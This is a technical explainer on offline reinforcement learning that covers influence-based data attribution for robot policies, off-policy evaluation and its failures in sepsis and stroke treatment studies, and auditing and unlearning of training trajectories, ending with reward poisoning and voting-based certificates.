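CUPID's tests covered three simulated tasks, with 300 demonstrations each, and three tasks on a real robot arm, with 120 to 160 each. The researchers allowed 100 trial runs per simulated task and 25 per real one.

| Task | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Simulated | About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance |
| Square | Simulated | Removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse |
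| Transport | Simulated, two arms | Filtering improved the policy |
| Figure-8 | Real, tying a rope | Success rate rose by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and choosing new ones |
| TuckBox | Real, moving a bin under a shelf-like cover | Success rose from 0% to 84–88% |
| Bookshelf | Real, pulling out a book | Success rose from 44% to 84% |

In TuckBox, two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, so the demonstrations of sliding got low scores. A policy trained on the filtered data picked the bin up more often. A competing method that learns to tell successful runs from failed ones could not work here because there were no successes.

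In the Bookshelf task, the robot should pull a book out horizontally if nothing is on top of it, and vertically if another book is stacked there. Both movements were equally common in the data, but most of the horizontal pulls had a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull with a white background, and removing them weakened the link between background and movement.

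These scores only identify demonstrations, so a person still has to look at them and notice the background. The trial runs must also include situations where the cue causes failures. An auditor who tested only shelves with nothing stacked on the target book would see the robot succeed, and the same demonstrations would score well.

In the simulated tasks, DemInf, which selects demonstrations by how skilful they look, kept demonstrations with better human quality ratings than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. In TuckBox and Bookshelf, DemInf favoured the more uniform movements, which caused the failures. Adding a quality measure to CUPID improved results in the simulated tasks and the rope task but worsened them in TuckBox and Bookshelf.

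*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the method as a way to trace failures after a robot goes into use, alongside monitors that detect failures as they develop. The method is hard to use in practice because scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients more efficiently for robot models with billions of parameters, which cuts the computation for 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. On six real tasks, a model trained on two thirds of the demonstrations, chosen by influence, succeeded in 68% of 150 trials. A model trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 60%, which is close enough to 68% that the difference could be chance, but one trained on a random two thirds succeeded in only 50%.

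Scoring demonstrations one at a time also ignores redundancy. Suppose there are three successful trial runs. Demonstrations 1 and 2 each raise the log-probability of the first run by 3 and have no effect on the others, while demonstration 3 raises that of the second run by 2.9. If we keep the two highest-scoring demonstrations, we choose 1 and 2, and neither supports the second run. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for demonstrations that affect the runs differently from those already chosen. The researchers used this method to choose simulated demonstrations to combine with real ones. Success on three real tasks was 65, 35 and 80 percentage points higher than with the whole simulated pool, although this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the bonus from that of filtering in general.

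### Replaying data or collecting it again

In all these calculations, changing the weight of one record leaves the other records unchanged, which is true of a fixed dataset. In online learning, a record also affects the policy that collects the next batch of data, so "what if this record had not counted?" can mean two things. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes replay, in which the altered learner trains on the same later data, from an intervention in which it collects new data itself. We can call the second recollection.

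The two can give opposite answers even in a two-round problem, as a simplified version of the paper's example shows. A learner chooses between a left and a right lever, each of which always gives a reward of 1. It starts with a 25% chance of pulling left. In the first round it pulls left, and the reward raises that chance to 50%. In the second round it divides 1.5 by the probability of the lever it pulled, then adds the result to the log-odds of pulling left if it pulled left, or subtracts it if it pulled right. The division gives more weight to unlikely pulls.

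Now suppose we reduce the weight of the first reward slightly, so that the learner enters the second round with a 49% chance of pulling left.

| | First reward at full weight | First reward at reduced weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pulling left in round two | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| Final chance of left, if it pulls left | 0.9526 | 0.9535 |
| Final chance of left, if it pulls right | 0.0474 | 0.0483 |
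| Average, replaying the original pulls | 0.5000 | 0.5009 |
| Average, collecting new pulls | 0.5000 | 0.4919 |

Under replay, the reduced weight makes "left" more likely in the end, whichever lever the learner pulled in round two. A left pull counts for more because it was less likely, and a right pull counts for less. By this measure, the first reward slightly discouraged pulling left. Under recollection, the learner also pulls left less often in round two. This opposing effect is about ten times as large, so the first reward is found to have encouraged pulling left, as one would expect.

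The paper proves that such reversals also occur when the right lever gives a reward slightly less often than the left. Even replay results for every possible sequence of later data would not solve the problem in general, because they leave out how a changed learner alters the data it receives. If the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known, reweighting the runs can correct for the change. The gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the policy never gets close to certainty.

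The two answers are the same when later data do not depend on the learner. An offline policy meets this condition because its dataset was complete before training began, so an auditor can treat replay as the right answer. This may stop being true once the policy is in use. If a company trains each version of a policy on logs from the previous version, a bad record in the first dataset can also affect which records enter the second.

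### How accurate are the estimates?

Most tests of how accurate influence estimates are in reinforcement learning come from the online case, which is harder. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case manageable by looking at one round of training at a time, during which the data are fixed. It uses TracIn, which does not need H. Each time a record takes part in an update, TracIn multiplies the record's gradient by the gradient of the quantity of interest, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Records that push the parameters in a helpful direction get positive scores.

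In a small grid-world called FrozenLake, the records with the most harmful scores tended to have wrong advantage estimates. An advantage estimate approximates how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. Some bad moves had positive estimates and some good moves had negative ones. Removing harmful records after each round made training more efficient.

However, looking at a single round can be misleading. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records in a moon-landing task that seemed harmful at first but improved the policy several rounds later. Their method follows a record's effect through all later updates. One version assumes later data stay the same, as in replay, while the full version estimates how the altered policy would change them.

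To check their estimates, they used the linear datamodeling score, which takes four steps to compute:

1. Pick many random subsets of the training records.
2. For each subset, add up the estimated influences of its records.
3. Retrain without the subset and measure how much the quantity of interest actually changes.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the actual changes.

A score of 1 means the estimates put the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means they are no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used 100 subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each subset to average out random variation, for a total of 3,200 retraining runs. To limit the computation, they looked at only two consecutive rounds of training.

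| Method | Ant, a four-legged walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, later data unchanged | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, full version | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF clearly beats TracIn, whose score on Ant is within the margin of error of zero. But RL-IF's scores of 0.19 and 0.22 are still low. If the estimates and the true effects are roughly normally distributed, it would correctly identify which of two random subsets has the higher effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

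The estimates were more accurate in FrozenLake, where the researchers tested removing single records. The full version's estimates correlated at 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.46 for the version that keeps later data unchanged and 0.54 for TracIn, although the last two figures are quite uncertain. The learning rate there was 50 times as high as for the two robots. This fits the theory that replay and recollection differ more when the learner takes larger steps.

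Weak estimates can still be useful for filtering, because errors about individual records partly cancel out over thousands of them. Liu and colleagues removed the records that seemed most harmful, usually a tenth of the data, and retrained. Across six tasks, this matched the performance of standard training with 43% less new data on average. On Ant, the highest average return rose from 734 to 1,643, but training took slightly longer overall to match the standard result because of the extra computation.

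A correlation of about 0.2 is much too low for an overseer who wants to blame one record for one decision, because the top of a ranked list will include many records that made no difference. The list could still save work by helping the overseer choose which groups of records to remove first in a retraining test.

### Policies that learn from their own estimates

CUPID estimates influence for policies trained by behavior cloning, and RL-IF does so for policies trained online. Nobody seems to have published a linear datamodeling score for policies trained offline with bootstrapped values, such as those from CQL or IQL. That score could be higher than RL-IF's because the dataset is fixed, which removes the problem of collecting data again, or lower because bootstrapping adds other problems.

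The derivation above assumed a parameter that minimises a fixed loss. In Q-learning, the targets also depend on the parameters, so reweighting one record changes the targets for earlier states, and the formula has to include that effect. Gottesman and co-workers derived exact formulas for one bootstrapped method of evaluating a fixed policy. But learning a policy also involves choosing the action with the highest value, and that choice does not change smoothly with the Q-values. A small change in them usually has no effect on the choice, but occasionally switches it to a different action.

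The two-step example shows that influence estimates can be wrong for groups of records. With a table of values and a maximum over recorded actions only, every estimated value matches its target exactly. The slope of the loss is therefore zero for every record, and so is each record's estimated influence. This is correct for any single record. The estimated influence of all ten A-L episodes together is also zero, but removing them makes the policy switch to B.

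The formula does better with the count penalty from the third section, because the penalty changes gradually as records are added or removed. With 106 episodes of A then L and 90 of B, A's value is 0.00043 higher than B's. The formula estimates that removing one A-L episode would reduce this lead by 0.00044, so it correctly predicts that the policy will switch to B. This works only if we estimate the influence on the difference between the two values and then check whether that difference changes sign.

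A researcher could measure the accuracy of such estimates without running the policy. Retraining would use the same fixed dataset, and anyone with the trained network can compute the difference between two Q-values in a recorded state. Most of the computation would go into retraining with several random seeds.

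## Can a policy be judged before it is used?

The surest way to judge a policy is to run it, but a hospital needs evidence that a treatment policy works before using it on patients. Off-policy evaluation is meant to provide that evidence by estimating how well a policy would perform, using data collected under a different policy.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance sampling averages the recorded returns, giving more weight to episodes that the new policy π would produce more often than the behaviour policy π_β did. An episode's weight is a product with one ratio per step:

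w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / π_β(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_β(a₁ | s₁)] × …

The estimate from N episodes is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ wᵢRᵢ

where Rᵢ is the discounted return of episode i. The transition probabilities cancel out, because the world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it.

In the two-step example, the behaviour policy took A 10% of the time and always followed it with L. For the policy "A, then L", each of the ten episodes with A has a weight of (1/0.1) × (1/1) = 10, and the episodes with B have a weight of 0. The estimate is 10 × 10 × 0.54 / 100 = 0.54, which is the policy's true value.

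For "A, then R", every weight is 0 because no episode contains R, so the estimate is 0, although the policy earns −0.9. Importance sampling is right on average only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take. The mistake is harmless here because B scores higher, at 0.5. But if a dataset scores each death as −1 and each survival as 0, an estimate of 0 means that nobody would die under the policy.

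The weights become unstable as episodes get longer. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random, and the new policy always picks the same one. In a 20-step task, about one episode in a million matches the new policy, and that episode gets a weight of about a million. With 1,000 recorded episodes, the estimate is 0 in 99.9% of datasets and about 1,000 times too high in the rest. Although the estimate is correct on average over all possible datasets, an auditor has only one dataset to work from.

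Small differences between policies also add up over many steps. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative. If the new policy picks the two actions 60% and 40% of the time instead of equally often, the effective sample size of 1,000 episodes is about 960 after one step, 460 after 20 steps and 20 after 100. For "A, then L" it is 10, in line with the coverage ratio of 10 in the fourth section.

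Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. This keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest recorded returns, but adds some bias. If one episode has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that episode's return.

### Learning the policy's values

Fitted Q evaluation learns Q-values for the new policy. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that the target uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one:

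target = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

The policy's estimated return is the average Q-value of its actions in the starting states. This method has no weights that can become extremely large, but it relies on predicted values for unrecorded actions. If the network predicts a value of 1.5 for R, as before, then the estimate for "A, then R" is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which repeats the error that made Q-learning choose this policy.

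Doubly robust estimates start from the Q-values and use importance weights to correct them:

V̂ = average of { Q(s₀, π(s₀)) + Σₜ γᵗ · wₜ · [rₜ + γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁)) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)] }

wₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t, and the square bracket is the target minus the Q-value. Suppose the network's Q-value is correct for L but is 0.8 instead of 0.54 for A. The bracket is then −0.26 in each of the ten episodes with A. Multiplied by a weight of 10 and averaged over all 100 episodes, these terms give a correction of −0.26, which lowers the estimate from 0.8 to the correct 0.54.

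The estimate is right on average if either the Q-values or the weights are right. But the correction uses the same unstable weights, so its accuracy also depends on the effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out. For "A, then R" the correction is zero, because A's value matches its target and no record contains R.

| Policy | True return | Importance sampling | Fitted Q evaluation | Doubly robust |
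|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, then L | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A, then R | −0.9 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Anyone choosing among these policies by fitted Q evaluation or the doubly robust estimate would pick the worst one.

### Tuning without trial runs

Designers need such estimates to choose an algorithm's settings, like the strength of a penalty. Benchmark studies usually avoid the problem by training policies with many settings and running them all in a simulator. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) object in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that the published scores then depend on how much tuning each team did, which papers rarely report. The choice of settings can change which algorithm performs best, as Omi and colleagues also found.

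Jackson and colleagues propose counting the trial runs used to choose a policy. For each algorithm, they train 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range. A selection procedure then picks one policy from a set of eight of these, using a limited number of trial episodes, and they report the true average return of its pick. Extra trials sometimes made the choice worse at first. Some policies for the one-legged Hopper were mediocre on average but occasionally scored higher than the better policies ever did, so a single lucky run could make them look best.

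In supervised learning, a designer can compare models by their errors on held-out data. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why this fails for Q-values. When outcomes are random, the squared difference between a Q-value and its target includes the target's variance, which depends on the Q-values being tested.

In the variant of the two-step example where A fails one time in ten with a loss of 5, suppose the held-out data contain ten records of A, including one failure, and nine records of L. The true Q-values have a total squared error of 27.6 on these records. Setting L to 0.14 and A to the average of its resulting targets lowers the total to 25.6, even though every record of L shows a reward of 0.6. The total falls because undervaluing L moves the targets for A's successes closer to the target for its failure.

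To avoid this, van der Laan and colleagues multiply each candidate's errors by the difference between its Q-values and a rival's, then average the products without squaring them, so lucky and unlucky outcomes cancel out. In this example, only the true values score 0. On Hopper, the method often chose more accurately than an earlier one of the same kind. But its theory assumes that the data cover everything the policy would do, so it gives no protection against a bad guess about R.

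Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well offline selection works in practice. They trained 256 policies with different settings on each of ten simulated tasks, then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value. They used three training algorithms, which were behaviour cloning, critic-regularised regression (a weighted form of cloning), and D4PG, which has no mechanism for keeping the policy near the data.

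The Q-values from training were too high on every task. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest Q-values but performed the worst. Fitted Q evaluation removed much of this overestimation. Its ranking of the policies from the two cloning methods correlated above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks, but the correlation stayed low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Offline selection thus worked best for policies close to the recorded behaviour. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies the same problem in healthcare.

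Fitted Q evaluation has its own settings, such as the size of its network. Paine and colleagues used default values and left open how to tune the settings.

Later results are less encouraging. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on ten problems, using five standard datasets and two algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC. Fitted Q evaluation's estimates correlated strongly with the true returns on four of the ten problems. Importance sampling and doubly robust estimates each did so on one.

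Their own method succeeded on six. It trains several models of the environment, runs the policy inside each, and takes the median return. If the results differ widely between models, that warns the designer that the data are too thin. In a separate test on data collected for broad coverage, a version of this method missed the true return by an average of 120 points for HalfCheetah and 70 for Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q evaluation. The HalfCheetah average excludes small datasets that the method's own check had already flagged.

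Testers can also allow a few real runs. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a varied set of policies offline, then fine-tunes the one with the highest optimistic forecast, switching when another policy's forecast becomes higher. If a simulator is available, testers can also look for avoidable mistakes. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, train a challenger policy offline on an agent's test logs and search for starting states where the challenger gets more reward than the agent.

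### Showing the decisive records to an expert

An estimate can depend heavily on a few odd records. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, find these records so that an expert can check them. The influence of transition j is the change in the estimate when j is missing, as a share of the estimate:

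influence = |V̂₋ⱼ − V̂| / |V̂|

They derive exact formulas that avoid refitting, for importance sampling and for two simple kinds of fitted Q evaluation. One of these values an action by averaging over similar recorded cases. They then apply these rules:

- If no transition has an influence above a threshold, such as 5%, the estimate appears stable.
- If some do, an expert checks whether they are typical. The analyst can correct or remove faulty records and repeat the evaluation.
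- If an influential transition leads to a state where the data contain nothing like the policy's next action, the data can't support an evaluation.

In the medical example, the policy is for intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. It recommends the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded cases. The evaluation data contained 6,863 transitions from 346 patient trajectories, and the method flagged six of the transitions.

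One flagged transition had an influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure had apparently dropped sharply, yet nobody gave treatment. An intensive care doctor saw that the patient was alert and had normal urine output, and concluded that the reading was an error or a brief, harmless dip. After the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, the transition was no longer influential. In another case, a patient deteriorated but received fluids only in the next time step, and the doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp.

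This takes little of an expert's time, but removing one record at a time can again miss problems that many records share. An evaluator that averages over similar cases has none for R, so it values "A, then R" at 0 whichever record is removed. No transition is influential, so the rule about missing next actions never applies. An auditor should therefore look for missing actions along the policy's whole path, regardless of how influential each record is.

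### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors support patients' blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between them is still in dispute. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both.

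According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. Its developers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states. They judged the policy by weighted importance sampling. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, the developers also reported that fewer patients died when doctors' doses matched the recommendations.

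In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed that neither kind of evidence is reliable. The researchers, who included some of the AI Clinician's developers, trained their own sepsis policy on similar records. Patients were again least likely to die when their doses were close to the recommended ones. But the researchers found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends low doses appears to agree with the doctors whose patients survived.

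Importance sampling left too few patients for a reliable estimate. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight, because the doctors' treatment had to match the policy at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. One weighted estimate ranked "never treat" above all the other policies, because the only patients treated that way were well enough to need neither drug.

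Jeter and co-workers raised similar objections to the AI Clinician itself. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that their policy was nothing like "never treat", because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors had given. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

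That is some support for individual decisions, but little for whole courses of treatment. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time at each of 13 steps, only about one patient in 8,000 would receive the policy's treatment throughout. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system needed prospective testing, on new patients, before any clinical use.

### Causes that the record omits

Data on more patients would not fix every problem. Suppose half the patients with an infection are severely ill. Doctors can see which patients these are, but the dataset doesn't record it. A drug lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50% for severe cases and from 20% to 10% for mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones.

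| Policy | Estimated deaths | True deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the drug | 46% | 30% |
| Never give the drug | 24% | 40% |

All three evaluation methods give these wrong estimates because of confounding. The treated patients were mostly severe cases, but nothing in the data shows this, and using more records doesn't correct the error.

Komorowski and colleagues discuss a possible example from Jeter's paper. A patient's blood pressure stayed at about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, well below the usual target of 65, while doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. The researchers suspected that factors missing from the record explained this. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) mentions one such factor, a family's decision to end life support. If the dataset omits that decision, an algorithm may learn that stopping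 treatment causes death.

Recorded causes can also mislead if they affect the reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies to choose drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Fitted Q evaluation estimated that one policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors, on a scale where full recovery and death are 1.4 apart. The difference was tiny but statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

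Rhee then subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival. The gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.29). The data come from a single registry, and the adjustment is a stress test, not a measurement of the drugs' true effect. Still, a hospital that relied only on the first result could have adopted the policy for no benefit.

Effective sample sizes have not improved much since 2018. For the stroke patients, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 people. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500 patients, even for a policy fitted to the doctors' own actions. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which describes a successor to the AI Clinician, caps the policy's importance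 weights at ten billion.

### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin. Patients in septic shock usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first, and vasopressin is added to it. A yes-or-no decision about one drug is easier to evaluate than a series of doses, because more patients will have been treated as any given policy recommends.

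The study covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), the policy was learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested on the rest. In Lesnick's summary of the main results, the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 µg/kg/min. Lesnick also reports that, after adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were 19% lower for patients whose treatment agreed with the policy.

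*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, calls this benefit larger than expected and advises caution. In pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, 19% lower odds of death correspond to a relative risk of 0.88, close to the most favourable end of that range. Both results could be right, since the trials mostly tested the drug rather than the best time to start it. But the OVISS result could also reflect a difference between patients that the adjustment missed. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

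The randomised trial VASSPR is designed to test directly when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two rules. One starts vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other waits until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because chance determines which rule applies, unrecorded differences between patients should balance out. Fewer deaths under the lower threshold would support starting early, but would not show that the learned policy is better than a fixed threshold.

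## What can an auditor do with the training data?

An offline policy learns about the world only from its dataset, so the dataset is a natural place to look for the causes of the policy's faults. In the two-step example, an auditor who reads the 100 episodes before training can see that R is missing. If the policy later fails, an investigator can remove some episodes, retrain and compare the two policies, because the other episodes stay the same.

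This argument assumes that the auditor has the dataset the developer actually used. Its practical value also depends on how much harm bad records can do and whether anyone can undo their effect.

### Did the developer use this dataset?

Suppose a hospital suspects that a company trained a treatment policy on its records without permission. Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ORL-AUDITOR*, describe a test that needs only the full dataset and a way to query the policy. It has four steps:

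1. Train a critic, a network that predicts the return after each recorded action.
2. Train 15 "shadow" policies on the dataset, each with a different random seed.
3. Feed the states of one recorded trajectory to the suspect policy and to every shadow policy. The critic values the actions they choose, which gives each policy a list of values, one per step.
4. Average the shadow policies' lists and measure how far each policy's list is from that average. If the suspect's distance is an outlier, conclude that the suspect did not learn from this trajectory. Otherwise, flag the trajectory as used.

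With 15 shadow policies and a significance level of 1%, a distance is an outlier if it is more than about 2.75 standard deviations from the mean.

The researchers tried this on three simulated tasks with four algorithms: behaviour cloning, BCQ, IQL and TD3+BC. When the suspect had trained on the dataset, the test flagged 95 to 99.9% of trajectories, depending on the task and algorithm. When the suspect had trained on a different dataset, the test cleared at least 95% of trajectories in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and algorithm. The exception was TD3+BC on a two-legged walker, where it cleared only 88%. Those policies had barely learned the task, so their behaviour contained little trace of any dataset.

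The test treats a suspect policy as trained on the data unless its distance is an outlier, so a 1% significance level means a roughly 1% chance of wrongly clearing a policy that used the data. It does not limit false accusations. A stricter level makes it harder to clear any policy, including one that did not use the data. When Du and colleagues lowered the level to 0.1%, the share of trajectories correctly cleared in the weakest combination fell by more than 10%. A hospital that takes a company to court would need to know the false accusation rate, which it can estimate only by testing policies it knows were trained on other data.

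Two datasets can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose another dataset for the two-step example contains 100 episodes of A then L. A policy trained on it takes A and then L, as do shadow policies that learn from the original data using only recorded actions. The test would flag the first policy even though it was not trained on the original data. Du and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in a moon-landing task, where one trajectory was hard to distinguish from those in other datasets. They suspect the trajectory showed a very basic strategy, such as firing the thrusters all the way down.

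A developer can also try to hide the evidence. Adding a little noise to the policy's actions hardly affected the test, and adding a lot made the policy perform worse. Combining five models was more effective in one case, TD3+BC on HalfCheetah, where the test flagged only 52% of the trajectories that the developer had used.

Telling whether a developer used a particular trajectory is harder when the rest of the data came from the same source. Du and colleagues split a dataset in half, trained on one half and found that older methods did no better than guessing at telling the halves apart. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a second test, TrajAuditor. Instead of training shadow policies from scratch, it briefly fine-tunes the original policy five times and adds small disturbances to the recorded states, which cuts the computing time by 97.8%.

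To evaluate TrajAuditor, the researchers set aside 1% to 15% of the trajectories and retrained without them. TrajAuditor flagged about 80% of the trajectories that were in the training data and, on average, less than 4% of those that were not. But it requires the original policy and its Q-values, which an outside auditor would rarely have. It is mainly useful for checking whether a developer has removed the effect of a trajectory.

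### Can a developer remove a trajectory's effect?

A developer may have to remove records because a patient asks, the records are faulty, or someone else owns them. Retraining without them is the most reliable method, but it took Gong and colleagues about 200 minutes for each simulated robot. Their faster method, TrajDeleter, modifies the existing policy in two phases.

The forgetting phase adjusts the policy π to maximise

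E_keep[Q(s, π(s))] − λ · E_forget[Q(s, π(s))]

The first average covers the states in the remaining trajectories and the second covers those in the trajectories to be forgotten, with λ = 1 by default. The policy therefore learns to choose actions with high estimated values in the first set of states and low ones in the second. The second phase, convergence training, adjusts the new Q-values on the remaining records to match the original ones. Removing this phase had the largest effect on Hopper, where the average return fell by about 1,300.

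The two phases together take 10,000 training steps and a little over three minutes, while retraining takes a million steps. The resulting policies earned average returns within about 2% of those of retrained policies. The table shows the share of supposedly forgotten trajectories that TrajAuditor still flagged, averaged over six algorithms and two amounts of deleted data.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
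|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

By this measure, TrajDeleter removed about 94% of the trajectories. However, TrajAuditor fails to detect about a fifth of the trajectories that a policy did learn from, so it would count some as forgotten even if the policy had not changed.

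Nearly all of TrajDeleter's failures involved the PLAS-P algorithm. On Hopper and the walker, TrajAuditor still flagged 41 to 61% of the deleted trajectories. Incomplete removal is a more likely explanation than an error by TrajAuditor. Gong and colleagues suggest that TrajAuditor may be at fault because it often fails to recognise the training data of PLAS-P policies, but that weakness would make it flag too few trajectories, not too many.

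TrajDeleter also has a more basic problem: its forgetting phase teaches the policy to act badly in the states of a deleted trajectory, whereas a policy not trained on that trajectory would simply have learned nothing from it about those states. Suppose the Q-values in the two-step example are all correct, including −1 for R, and the developer deletes the ten A-L episodes. The second state now appears only in deleted records, so the forgetting phase pushes the policy towards R, the worst action. In a hospital, one patient's deletion request could lead to worse treatment for similar patients. The robots' returns show no such harm, probably because the remaining data contained many similar trajectories.

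Convergence training can also preserve the effect of data the developer wants to remove. In the maze from the first section, walking from the start to the junction is worth 0.9 only because someone else walked from the junction to the goal. If the developer deletes the walk to the goal, retraining on the remaining data would give the walk to the junction a value of 0. Convergence training pulls that value back towards the original 0.9. TrajAuditor would not detect this, because it checks only states in the deleted trajectories.

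The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that approximate removal may not satisfy the law, so a hospital that wants to be sure it complies would have to retrain the policy without the erased data.

### How much harm can bad records do?

Even a few bad records can change a decision if they concern an action that is rare in the data. Suppose someone alters the rewards in a share ε of the episodes, and a share p of all episodes contain the action in question. If rewards lie within a range of width W, the action's average reward can move by up to

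ε · W / p

In the two-step example, rewards run from −1 to 1, so W is 2. Altering one episode in 100 can move the average for L by up to 0.2, but the average for B by only about 0.02. If one of the ten rewards for L changes from 0.6 to −1, the average falls to 0.44. This lowers the value of A to 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40, so a learner that considers only recorded actions switches to B.

For a policy that always takes the action, 1/p is the coverage ratio from the fourth section. Poor coverage therefore increases the effects of both bad records and chance. Errors due to chance shrink as the dataset grows, but the possible shift from bad records stays the same if they remain 1% of the dataset.

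A learner could use the median reward instead of the average. The median for L would still be 0.6, so the altered record would have no effect. But in the variant where A fails one time in ten with a loss of 5, the real failures wouldn't affect the median either, and A would look better than B. Nothing in the dataset distinguishes a false record from a real but rare failure, so somebody has to investigate what happened.

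Unlike an offline learner, an online learner could try an action again. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Zhang and co-workers that offline learning is harder to protect against altered data than online learning. The proof covers problems with a linear structure. Zhang's team also developed a learning algorithm for these problems, with guarantees that hold with high probability. Deliberately planted records can also cause behaviour that ordinary tests do not reveal.

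### Certificates from voting

COPA, the method of Wu and colleagues, can guarantee that a limited number of altered trajectories will not change a decision. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the dataset into parts. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to one part using only the contents of that trajectory, so altering one record does not move any others.
2. Train a separate policy on each part.
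3. In each state, let the policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

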